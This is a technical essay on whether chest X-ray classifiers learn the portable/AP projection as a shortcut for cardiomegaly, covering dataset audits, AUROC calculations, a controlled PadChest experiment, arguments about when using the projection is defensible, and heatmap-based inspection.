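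Patients differ in more than age and sex. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) includes a table of about 141,000 films in which the AP share ranges from 66.1 per cent for Hispanic patients to 75.9 per cent for white patients. If the groups also differ in heart disease or access to care, some of that difference will remain in the adjusted ratio.

The auditor should also keep the unadjusted ratio. The adjusted ratio helps explain the association, but a network trains on the films without any adjustment for age.

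### The NIH films

Yayan carried out most of this audit on the NIH collection. He took every frontal film with a clear projection and a recorded age and sex, which gave 67,299 PA films (60 per cent) and 44,805 AP films (40 per cent). He then fitted a separate logistic regression for each of five findings, adjusted for age and sex. All five were more common on AP films. The adjusted odds ratio was highest, at 3.27, for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. For cardiomegaly it was 1.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.28).

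He does not report the raw rates by projection, but one can estimate them. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) counts 2,776 NIH films with cardiomegaly, about 2.5 per cent of the total. With an odds ratio of 1.19, that implies cardiomegaly on roughly 2.7 per cent of AP films and 2.3 per cent of PA films. This estimate uses the adjusted odds ratio in place of the raw one, which is reasonable here because the AP and PA groups barely differ in age and their shares of men differ by only three percentage points.

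Yayan states that the dataset contains 120,120 films from 32,717 patients, but both figures appear to be mistakes. Bustos and colleagues give 112,120 films and 30,805 patients for the NIH dataset, and 32,717 patients for its forerunner, ChestX-ray8. Yayan's film count is probably a typing error. It makes his selection look stricter than it was, because he left out only 16 films, not about 8,000. The error does not affect the odds ratios, which describe nearly the whole collection.

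The repeated films matter more, because this kind of logistic regression treats every film as a separate piece of evidence, and the collection has an average of 3.6 films per patient. Yayan acknowledges that his confidence intervals may be too narrow and says he could not correct for this because patient identifiers were not consistently available. Other researchers have been able to use the identifiers. *Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs* (2021) used 1,440 NIH films from 1,440 different patients.

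As a rough estimate, if every patient had 3.6 films that all carried the same information, the correction would widen the interval by a factor of about 1.9 on the log scale, and the range for cardiomegaly would become 1.03 to 1.38. The patients who have far more films than average could widen it further, while patients with films of both projections could narrow it. The excess of cardiomegaly on AP films is probably real, but the evidence for it is less firm than the published interval suggests.

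The abstract also says the associations were consistent across age and sex, but the paper reports subgroup results only for infiltration, a loose term for abnormal shadowing in the lungs, and for an exploratory category that combines it with consolidation. The infiltration association was reasonably consistent across four age groups, with odds ratios between 1.74 and 2.04. The paper doesn't show whether the cardiomegaly association is equally stable, and there is reason to doubt it because enlarged hearts are much rarer in young people.

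The data don't include any measure of illness, and the hospital is unusual. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, the NIH treats patients for free and selects them based on whether its institutes are studying their illness. An ordinary emergency department may use portable X-ray machines for a very different mix of patients, so 1.19 is a poor estimate for other hospitals.

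### How well projection alone predicts the label

The performance of a hypothetical model that scores every AP film 1 and every PA film 0 shows more directly than an odds ratio how much a network could gain from using the projection. This model's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of films with the disease that are AP, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of films without the disease that are AP.

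The diseased film in a random pair scores higher with probability TPR × (1 − FPR), and the two films tie when they have the same projection. Counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\right] = 0.5 + \frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

An auditor who has the films can read both rates off the table of counts, but one who has only a published odds ratio has to estimate them. In the NIH data, 40 per cent of all films are AP, and because cardiomegaly is rare, the share among films without it (the FPR) is also close to 0.40. The odds that such a film is AP are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.19 gives odds of 0.793 for films with cardiomegaly, or a TPR of 0.442. The AUROC is 0.5 + 0.042/2, or about 0.52.

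| Finding in the NIH films | Adjusted odds ratio, AP against PA | 95% confidence interval | AUROC from projection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 3.27 | 3.07–3.48 | 0.64 |
| Infiltration | 1.90 | 1.84–1.96 | 0.58 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 1.66 | 1.60–1.72 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | 1.63 | 1.57–1.70 | 0.56 |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.19 | 1.10–1.28 | 0.52 |

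The odds ratios are from Yayan, and the last column applies the calculation above to them. In the NIH collection, the AP label alone is a weak proxy for cardiomegaly and a noticeably stronger one for consolidation, so consolidation is a better place to start looking for a projection shortcut in a model trained on these films.

Cardiomegaly might be more strongly associated with portable films than with AP films as a whole. If half of the AP films were portable, and the other half had the same cardiomegaly rate as PA films, the rate on portable films would have to be about 3.2 per cent to produce the AP average. Knowing which films were portable would still give an AUROC of only about 0.53. A higher AUROC would require portable films to be a small minority with a very high rate, or cardiomegaly to be rarer on fixed-machine AP films than on PA films.

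The same odds ratio can yield different AUROCs, depending on the mix of projections. In a collection with 85 per cent AP films, an odds ratio of 3.27 for a rare finding gives an AUROC of about 0.55 instead of 0.64, because in most pairs of one film with the finding and one without, both films are AP and therefore tie.

Sampling can push the projection-only AUROC to either extreme. The 1,440 NIH films mentioned above included 360 for each combination of projection and cardiomegaly status, so the AUROC in that sample is exactly 0.5. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment with 433 PadChest films in which every training film with cardiomegaly was AP and every normal one was PA, so projection alone predicts the training label perfectly (an AUROC of 1). The experimenters created that association on purpose, so it does not show how strong the association naturally is in PadChest.

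### Cardiomegaly by view in the other datasets

Published tables for CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest tend to report diseases and projections separately, so they don't show how often each disease appears in each projection. Chandrashekar and colleagues plot the rate of each finding by view for the Boston test set but do not give the numbers. That test set would be a poor guide to the training set anyway, because Johnson and colleagues enriched it with abnormal films.

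Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, list 5,737 films with cardiomegaly among 35,892 PA films from Boston, or 16 per cent. They had already discarded films to make the classes more even, so this is not the missing rate for Boston's PA films.

Only the overall cardiomegaly rate and the share of AP films remain. These two figures still set an upper limit on the projection-only AUROC, which would be reached if every film with cardiomegaly were AP.

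| Dataset | Films with cardiomegaly | AP share of frontal films | Ceiling on AUROC from projection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 20% | 60.5% | 0.75 |
| CheXpert | 13% | about 85% | 0.59 |
| NIH | 2% | 40% | 0.81 |
| PadChest | 9% | about 17% | 0.96 |

The cardiomegaly rates come from *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*. The AP share for Boston is the figure from Kim and colleagues, taken here to cover all AP films. The CheXpert share comes from *LaB-RAG* (2024), whose developers picked one image per examination and preferred PA to AP, so the true AP share may be slightly higher. The PadChest share excludes children's films and rib views, and it is approximate because the published projection counts add up to 167,552, more than the 160,868 images in the final collection.

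The ceiling is informative for CheXpert. If cardiomegaly is at least as common on AP films as on PA films, projection alone cannot predict it with an AUROC above 0.59, because most films without cardiomegaly are also AP. In the other three datasets, the ceiling is too high to be informative, so the auditor has to do the count.

Comparing datasets also cannot establish the association between AP films and cardiomegaly within any one of them, because their hospitals, patients and labelling methods differ. CheXpert has the largest share of AP films but less cardiomegaly than MIMIC-CXR, and PadChest has the smallest share but more cardiomegaly than the NIH collection.

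Those differences do matter to anyone who trains on all four collections together. Even if cardiomegaly were equally common on AP and PA films within each dataset, combining the rates and shares above with the approximate number of films in each collection would give a pooled rate of about 14 per cent on AP films and 11.5 per cent on PA films. The resulting odds ratio of about 1.3 would come entirely from pooling, and it is larger than the one Yayan found in the NIH films.

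### What the metadata leave out

No metadata field in these collections records whether the word PORTABLE is visible on the film, so the auditor has to look at the images or run text-recognition software on them. A sensible sample is a few hundred films from each of the four cells, to check whether a marker is more common on films with cardiomegaly within the same projection. If none of 300 randomly chosen films from a cell carries a given marker, it is probably on fewer than 1 per cent of the films in that cell.

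Looking at films also catches wrong entries in the view field. Checking every film would be slow, but a view classifier can flag those where its prediction conflicts with the metadata, and a person can then determine the view from the shoulder blades and other landmarks. Because the classifier only selects films for review, its errors do little harm.

Medical devices are harder to audit because some datasets label them, but incompletely. Bustos and colleagues found tubes in 10,776 PadChest examinations and catheters in 6,167, but caution that radiologists do not systematically report devices. Whether they mention a pacemaker or a catheter depends on the clinical context, the department that requested the film and the radiologist's workload. A film without a device label may therefore still show a device. Converting the labels to a common scheme can lose more of them. *Medical foundation models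 converge less under label supervision* counts support devices on only 2,294 PadChest films, compared with 58 per cent of the films in CheXpert. Chest drains are the exception, since researchers have annotated them by hand.

The cardiomegaly label can also be wrong, though it is hard to define an error on AP films. *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* (2020) measured the cardiothoracic ratio by computer on 6,004 AP films from NIH and CheXpert. The measurement agreed with the label on 67.1 per cent of the NIH films and 69.8 per cent of the CheXpert films. When the measurement indicated an enlarged heart but the label did not, the ratio was usually between 0.5 and 0.6, and the paper suggests that human readers re-examine the labels in this range. But magnification on an AP film would also put many normal hearts in this range, so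 some of those labels may be right and the 0.5 threshold wrong.

Human readers may not settle it either. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of labels for the same roughly 650 films. One set of labels made from the images marks cardiomegaly on 23.5 per cent of the films, and another marks it on 3.2 per cent. If the readers behind two such sets also differ in how they allow for the projection, the odds ratio will depend on whose labels the auditor uses.

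Recent reviews of the public datasets have found many more traces of an image's origin than the view field records. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) draws on 655,176 frontal films from several collections and identifies visible man-made artefacts as an obvious source of bias. Rafferty and colleagues list printed text and side markers in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, tubes and drains in the many intensive-care films from Boston, and differences in how each institution shrank images and adjusted contrast. They also note that pacemakers and defibrillators in CheXpert can stand in for chronic heart disease, which makes them a more direct proxy for cardiomegaly than the projection.

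Rafferty and colleagues then trained a network to identify which of the four datasets a film came from, and it was right almost every time. They had used only PA films, so the network presumably could not tell the datasets apart by projection. Even if an auditor balances AP and PA films perfectly, a network can still have many other ways to recognise where a film was taken.

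## Judging whether a model will learn the projection, and whether that is an error

An audit shows how much a network could gain from the projection, but not whether the network will learn to use it. That depends on how well the network can assess the heart and how much easier the projection is to detect. Using the projection is not necessarily a mistake, because it carries real information about the patient and can make a model more accurate overall.

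### Why training rewards the proxy

Suppose a share $r$ of the films that a network cannot distinguish from one another have a cardiomegaly label. The network gives all of these films the same score $p$, so its average loss on them is the earlier loss formula with $r$ in place of $y$. This loss is lowest at $p = r$. If the network cannot distinguish AP from PA films, it has to give both the same score when the hearts look the same. Learning to distinguish them would let it score each projection at that projection's rate of cardiomegaly labels among such films, which lowers the loss whenever the two rates differ.

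Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. With $D$ for cardiomegaly, $v$ for the projection and $h$ for what the film shows of the heart, the log-odds of disease are

$$\log\frac{P(D\mid h,v)}{P(\bar D\mid h,v)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(D)}{P(\bar D)}}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(v\mid D)}{P(v\mid \bar D)}}_{\text{projection}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(h\mid D,v)}{P(h\mid \bar D,v)}}_{\text{heart}}$$

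If a collection has equal numbers of AP and PA films, with cardiomegaly on 20 per cent of the AP films and 10 per cent of the PA films, the odds ratio is 2.25. Two-thirds of the films with cardiomegaly are AP, compared with 47 per cent of those without it, so an AP projection adds log(0.667/0.471), or 0.35, to the log odds of cardiomegaly. A borderline heart might have an appearance that is four times as common with cardiomegaly as without it.

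| Contribution to the log-odds (rounded) | AP film | PA film |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (15% of all films) | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Projection | +0.35 | −0.46 |
| Heart | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Total | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The evidence from the heart is the same in both columns, yet a hospital that flags scores above 0.4 would flag only the AP film. The difference matters most for borderline hearts. If the heart's appearance were 100 times as common with cardiomegaly as without it, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.92, and the hospital would flag both films.

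In the NIH films, Yayan's odds ratio of 1.19 would justify a much smaller adjustment, from 0.50 on a PA film to 0.54 on an AP film. For consolidation, an odds ratio of 3.27 would justify an adjustment from 0.50 to 0.77.

The network's gain from learning the projection also depends on how much information it can already extract from the heart. The next table uses the same invented collection and varies the quality of the single heart sign available to the network.

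| Heart sign available to the network | Lowest loss without the projection | Lowest loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.0100 |
| Present on 80% of films with cardiomegaly, 10% of others | 0.267 | 0.261 | 0.0062 |
| Present on 98% of films with cardiomegaly, 2% of others | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.0015 |

The association between projection and disease is the same in all three rows, but the saving shrinks by a factor of almost seven as the heart becomes easier to read. The odds ratio in the training data is therefore not enough on its own to predict how much a model will rely on the projection.

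### What makes the reliance stronger

These calculations describe a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, but real networks can rely on a proxy more than the evidence warrants. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They varied both properties in generated datasets with two hidden features and found that deep networks tend to over-rely on the more available feature at the expense of a more predictive one.

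Speed of learning may be part of the reason. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. A network learns labels fastest when they line up with the kernel's leading directions. In the paper's theory for linear networks, those directions also keep a larger influence after training converges.

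The loss formula suggests one way a network that learns the projection early could keep relying on it. During training, each film pushes its own log-odds in proportion to the gap between its label and its score. A film with cardiomegaly (label 1) that scores 0.5 exerts a push of 0.5. If the network has already used the projection to raise the score to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so the network learns little about the heart from that film.

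Marks of acquisition are highly available in X-rays. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, passed 23,602 hip films through a network trained on everyday photographs. The model of scanner explained 59 per cent of the variation along the main axis of the resulting features and was the best predictor of eight of the first ten axes. These axes are roughly the leading directions of the tangent kernel for a simple classifier built on those features. Models trained on the films identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 but fractures with only 0.78.

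The fracture model depended on this kind of information. On test films chosen so that fracture risk was the same across patient traits and hospital variables such as scanner and department, its AUROC fell to 0.52. When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, that model's AUROC stayed at 0.99. This test was weaker because they had fewer variables to match on, but the result fits the table above, where a proxy adds little to a network that detects the disease almost perfectly.

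Chest films offer a cleaner test of how the strength of the correlation matters. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) details the pneumonia work mentioned earlier. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. The middle column below applies the two-group AUROC formula from the audit to the hospitals' pneumonia rates.

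| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC from hospital alone | Network's AUROC on new films from the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 |

The networks' scores rose as the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals grew, whichever hospital had the higher rate, but the gain did not carry over to a third hospital system. A tight correlation also leaves few counterexamples. In the most extreme sets, only 10 of the 10,000 patients from the low-rate hospital had pneumonia.

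*Stable but Wrong* includes an experiment on counterexamples that uses small photographs instead of X-rays. The researchers trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, then continued training with a faint square in the corner of every car picture. After 20 more passes through the data, the share of unmarked cars it recognised fell from about 90 per cent to about 62 per cent. Adding the square to pictures of other objects changed 34 per cent of its predictions. Training on a few marked pictures of other objects, mixed with unmarked cars, lowered that figure to about 10 per cent. Training on the same pictures without the square lowered it much less, so most of the reduction came from the counterexamples themselves.

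Ordinary chest X-ray collections contain many counterexamples to the projection shortcut. By the audit's estimates, about 1,550 of the 2,776 NIH films with cardiomegaly are PA. A network trained on such a collection would do badly if it treated a PA projection as proof of a normal heart.

Image size may also matter. Zech and colleagues shrank their films to 224 by 224 pixels, as is common with networks first trained on photographs, and suggest, without testing it, that the lost detail may push a model towards confounding factors. This seems less of a concern for cardiomegaly than for pneumonia, because the heart is large. If a film 40 cm wide becomes 224 pixels wide, a rise of 0.05 in the cardiothoracic ratio of a 30 cm chest still widens the heart by about 8 pixels. Printed letters 5 mm high shrink to under 3 pixels and may be unreadable, though a network could still detect them as a bright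 smudge in the usual corner.

### A controlled experiment with PadChest

The PadChest example in *Stable but Wrong* provides the most direct evidence on projection and cardiomegaly. The researchers selected 218 films with cardiomegaly and 215 that PadChest labels only as normal. They built the training set so that every film with cardiomegaly was AP and every normal film was PA. The same was true of the validation set, but the test set included PA films with cardiomegaly and normal AP films. The films and labels were real, and no patient appeared in more than one set.

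They took ResNet-18, a fairly small network already trained on everyday photographs, gave it a single output for cardiomegaly and trained it for 20 passes through the 275 training films. They kept the version with the best AUROC on the 48 validation films. That version correctly classified every training film and 97.9 per cent of the validation films.

| Projection of test film | Diseased films it got right | Normal films it got right |
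|---|---|---|
| AP | 29 of 29 | 11 of 28 |
| PA | 10 of 25 | 27 of 28 |

The network was right on 98.2 per cent of the aligned cases, which follow the link in the training films, but on only 39.6 per cent of the 53 association-broken cases, which reverse it. There was no sign of this difference in the training or validation results.

A model that used only the projection would have scored close to zero on the broken cases, because it would have called every AP film diseased and every PA film normal. This network got 21 of the 53 right, so it must have used something else too. The heart is the obvious candidate, but the network could also have used traces of bedside care, such as tubes and monitor leads. If it had learned to associate cardiomegaly with these as well as with AP geometry, it could have classified a normal AP film correctly because the patient had no tubes, without using the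 heart at all.

The result also can't show how much the network relied on the projection rather than the heart. With 53 cases, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from about 28 to 53 per cent, so the true accuracy could be no worse than a coin toss. The experiment has no comparison network trained on a balanced set of the same size. Some of the errors may come from training on only 275 films, since a normal heart on an AP film is hard to recognise if the training set contained none.

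The projection predicted the label perfectly in the training films, so training did not favor using the heart over the projection. In the NIH collection, the projection alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.52. The experiment shows that a standard network will learn a projection shortcut when the data allow it, and that ordinary validation will not reveal the shortcut. It can't show how much a model trained on a natural mix of films relies on the projection. *Stable but Wrong* presents the example as motivation and excludes it from its main evaluation.

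### The case for using the projection

A defender of the model could accept all of this and still argue that the model is not making an error. Bedside patients are sicker, heart disease is one of the reasons, and the log-odds calculation is the correct way to combine evidence. Doctors reason the same way when they take a patient's condition into account. The link between severe illness and bedside films also exists in every hospital, unlike a marker that only one department uses.

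In the hip study, hospital variables alone, such as the department, the scanner and the priority of the order, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction. A model that discards this kind of information may therefore lose accuracy.

The defence works best if the model's score is used on its own. Usually a clinician combines the score with other knowledge, including the fact that the patient is in bed. In the worked example, the borderline AP film scored 0.50. A clinician who believes the score reflects only the heart would compare it with the 15 per cent baseline and infer evidence of 5.7 to 1, when the heart supplied only 4 to 1. Applying that to the 20 per cent rate among bedside patients gives a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.50, because it counts the projection twice. For the PA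 film, the same reasoning gives 0.22 instead of 0.31, so the error also makes a walking patient look healthier.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting. They combined the image model's score with patient data as if the two were independent, which they consider close to what a clinician would do without knowing how the model works. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on image and patient data together. Adding hospital variables raised these figures to 0.90 and 0.91. The losses are small, and the combined score still did better than patient data alone. But AUROC measures only how well scores rank cases. Double counting can make probabilities too high or too low while barely changing the ranking, and a doctor deciding how to treat one patient needs an accurate probability.

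Another objection concerns who benefits. For example, a model might read 10,000 AP and 10,000 PA films, with the same disease rates as before, and flag those that score above 0.3. If the heart evidence, in log-odds, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of +2 for patients with cardiomegaly and −2 for the rest, the within-view AUROC is 0.92.

| | Heart only | Heart and projection |
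|---|---|---|
| AP cases found, of 2,000 | 1,422 | 1,535 |
| PA cases found, of 1,000 | 711 | 627 |
| All cases found, of 3,000 | 2,133 | 2,162 |
| False alarms | 1,265 | 1,240 |

In total, the model that uses the projection is slightly better on both counts. It finds 113 more cases among patients X-rayed at the bedside but misses 84 more among patients who could walk to the X-ray room. Those 84 may be the worse cases to miss, because doctors already watch bedbound patients closely and may well know about the heart failure, whereas an enlarged heart in someone who came in for a cough could be a new finding. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about chest drains, which treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the drain could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

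The defence also depends on the association being more stable than it is. Its direction may hold almost everywhere, but the size of the correct adjustment depends on local practice, which can change quickly. *Enhance Portable Radiograph for Fast and High Accurate COVID-19 Monitoring* (Le, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that American College of Radiology guidelines made portable films the preferred imaging for suspected COVID-19. Technicians could bring the machine to the patient's room and decontaminate it afterwards, which carried less risk of infection than moving the patient through the hospital. A portable film then no longer implied that the patient was too ill to travel.

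Suppose this doubled the number of AP films in the example, and the added patients had cardiomegaly at the PA rate of 10 per cent. The rate on AP films would fall from 20 to 15 per cent. The borderline AP film should now score 0.41, but a model trained before the change would still give it 0.50. Le and colleagues describe the guidance and the reason for it but don't report its effect on any model, so the size of this error is only illustrative.

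Smaller changes could have similar effects. Zech and colleagues later found a likely reason their network recognised the hospital department so well. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient films (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). A model that had learned to associate these image differences with pneumonia would make errors once the hospital moved the machines between departments, even if the patients stayed the same.

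### When using the projection is defensible

Using the projection to correct a measurement is different from using it as a sign of illness. The heart term in the log-odds formula depends on the view because the same cardiothoracic ratio is stronger evidence of an enlarged heart on a PA film than on an AP film. Suppose the ratio averages 0.44 for normal hearts and 0.54 for enlarged ones on PA films, and 0.49 and 0.59 on AP films, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in each group. A ratio of 0.52 is then 6.5 times as likely with an enlarged heart as with a normal one on a PA film, but 3.5 times as likely with a normal heart as with an enlarged one on an AP film.

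With the disease rates used above, a film with that ratio should score 0.42 if it is PA and 0.07 if it is AP. The higher rate of disease among AP patients raises the score a little, but the correction for magnification lowers it far more. A well-trained model could therefore lower its score when it detects signs of an AP projection, provided the labels reflect the true size of the heart and not just the width of its shadow.

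*CARE-X* (2026), a system that interprets chest X-rays with a vision-language model, makes this correction explicitly by applying different thresholds to AP and PA films for cardiomegaly and for widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The paper compares a version that infers the view from the image with one that receives the true view, to measure the harm done by mistaking the view. This use of the projection has a physical basis, and anyone can inspect the thresholds.

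It is easy to correct for magnification in the wrong direction. In *Ranking-Aware Prompt Optimization for Multimodal Clinical Diagnosis*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rewrite their own instructions for diagnosing films from the Boston collection. The models received the view as text along with the image. One search, which selected instructions by accuracy, produced a cardiomegaly prompt stating that the heart appears larger on AP films, "so cardiomegaly is more likely if the silhouette is large". Magnification is a reason to draw the opposite conclusion, because it can make a normal heart look large. The prompt also warns that the heart may look larger on portable films because of positioning, but it still applies a ratio of 0.5 to both views.

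That prompt served as a baseline. The researchers' own method, which selects instructions by how well they rank cases, produced a prompt without that line. The new prompt still tells the model not to rule out cardiomegaly on an unclear or portable film without strong clinical or laboratory evidence, and it also makes no allowance for magnification. The test AUROC for cardiomegaly was 0.71 with the new method and 0.68 with the baseline, but the prompts differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the lines about projection. Both searches also used data with an unusually high share of cardiomegaly cases, 78.7 per cent, because the researchers had dropped films with uncertain or missing labels. Instructions that lean towards "yes" would therefore seldom look wrong.

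Using the projection as evidence of illness is harder to justify, but it could be reasonable in some settings. For example, if a program sorts films before anyone has seen the patient, no clinician is there to count the evidence twice. The hospital would need to estimate the adjustment from its own recent films, update it when practice changes and check how many cases the program misses among walking patients. It would also be safer to add the adjustment as a separate, visible step after a model that assesses only the heart, so that a clinician who already knows the patient is in bed could switch it off.

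For a model that is already trained, the two uses predict different responses to a change of projection.

| What the model does | Same shadow, with signs of an AP film added | Same heart, filmed AP instead of PA |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the projection | Score unchanged | Score rises with the wider shadow |
| Corrects for magnification | Score falls | Score roughly unchanged |
| Treats AP as a sign of illness | Score rises | Score rises |

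A model can use the signs of the projection in both of the last two ways at once, and the effects then partly cancel. If its score barely moves when those signs change, the model may be ignoring them or using them in both ways.

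## Inspecting a trained model with heatmaps and probes

An auditor who has the trained network can inspect it for signs that it uses the projection. John Zech did this with heatmaps in 2018, and his blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, is the source of the PORTABLE example. Other researchers have since used linear probes to look for information in the network's activations instead of in regions of the film.

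### How the heatmap works

The last convolutional layer of Zech's network divides a film into a 7 by 7 grid and produces a set of activations for each of the 49 cells. To score the film, the network averages each activation over the grid, multiplies the averages by learned weights and adds them up. The total is the log-odds of the disease. The heatmap skips the averaging and applies the same weights to each cell separately. Zech and colleagues give the formula in their pneumonia paper, and for a single disease it becomes

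$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k X_{k,ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Y_{ij}}}, \qquad \text{heat}_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $X_{k,ij}$ is activation $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, the $\beta$ values are the weights, and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ is the share of all films with the disease, about 2.5 per cent for cardiomegaly in the NIH data. A cell with a probability of 25 per cent gets a heat of ln 10, or 2.3, and one with a probability of 1.25 per cent gets −0.7.

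Training fitted only the score of the whole film, whose log-odds is the mean of the 49 values of $Y$. It did not make each cell's probability accurate as a diagnosis of its own patch of film. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in networks of this kind the map is an exact rearrangement of the score. The map therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

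By the same arithmetic, a bright square may have little effect on the film's score. Suppose the word PORTABLE raises the probability in one cell from 2.5 to 50 per cent. The cell's heat goes from 0 to 3.0, which would stand out on any map. Its log-odds rise by 3.66, but the film's log-odds rise by only 3.66/49, or 0.075, which moves a borderline score from 0.50 to 0.52. The real effect could be larger, because each cell draws on a wide area of the film and several cells may respond to the same word.

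### What Zech saw

Zech began with NIH films that showed cardiomegaly. On one, the network gave positive weight to a massive heart, but also to the edges of the image, the word PORTABLE and the letter L that marks the patient's left side. He thought the L was probably specific to that portable machine. On another film, the network gave positive weight to the heart but negative weight to the cells around the side marker. This film came from a fixed scanner, perhaps in an outpatient office, where large hearts would be rarer. Zech concluded that the network used the heart and then adjusted its estimate up or down according to the scanner.

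The heatmaps for pneumonia were worse than those for cardiomegaly. The network gave one film a 5 per cent probability of pneumonia, which put it at the 97.5th percentile in a collection where the baseline was 1.2 per cent. The strongest positive weights lay along the lower edges of the frame, and two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung had negative weights. Another film, with a score of 2.4 per cent (88th percentile), had a large negative weight on the patch that looked like pneumonia and positive weights on the edges, the side markers and the word PORTABLE. Zech's impression was that the network relied on such cues more for pneumonia than for cardiomegaly, probably because pneumonia is harder to see. We would expect this if a proxy reduces the training loss less when the disease itself is easy to see.

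These maps are a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but they are weak evidence of how much it matters. Zech showed a handful of films, and the heart examples all had cardiomegaly, so they don't show what the network does with the word PORTABLE when the heart is normal. He also had no metadata on which films were portable, so he could not check his reading of the markers. A heatmap cell that covers the word also covers background and perhaps part of a shoulder, and any of these might have produced the weight. Masking the word could measure its effect on the score, but he did not report that effect.

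### Tests with planted cues

Researchers can test a heatmap method by planting a shortcut and checking whether the map shows it. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports such a test on a classifier that builds a picture of the features it associates with each disease. The text "CXR-ROOM1" was added to CheXpert films with cardiomegaly, and it then appeared clearly in the classifier's picture of cardiomegaly. It also appeared faintly in the picture for edema (fluid in the lungs), which had not been linked to the tag but often accompanies an enlarged heart. An explanation can therefore reveal a printed word, at least when someone knows to look for it.

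Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know the cue. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images that a model had put in another class. They counted the model as reliant on the cue if it switched to the class trained with the cue more than 85 per cent of the time. Their normal models switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

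Most of the researchers' maps were gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map, which puts all its weight on the tag. The maximum score is 1, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

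The false alarms are more worrying for anyone reading a map of a portable film. Normal models, which ignored the tag, still produced maps whose similarity to the ideal tag map was 0.46 to 0.61. A gradient map can therefore highlight a printed word that has almost no effect on the diagnosis. Zech's maps are less prone to this error because each cell is an actual part of the model's score, though the cells are too coarse to separate the word from its surroundings.

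Adebayo and colleagues also compared reliant and normal models on hand X-rays without the tag, as an auditor might if the cue were missing from the sample. The similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that an auditor would not detect the reliance from the maps. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.35 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. However, an auditor with only one model has no normal map for comparison.

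Their user study is stronger evidence on this point. They showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend it on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw a gradient map gave a median of 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible cues. The only group with a median of 2 knew about the cues and used a different tool, which tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance. The participants were not radiologists and the images showed dogs, not chests, so the study is weak evidence of how often a radiologist would spot a suspicious marker.

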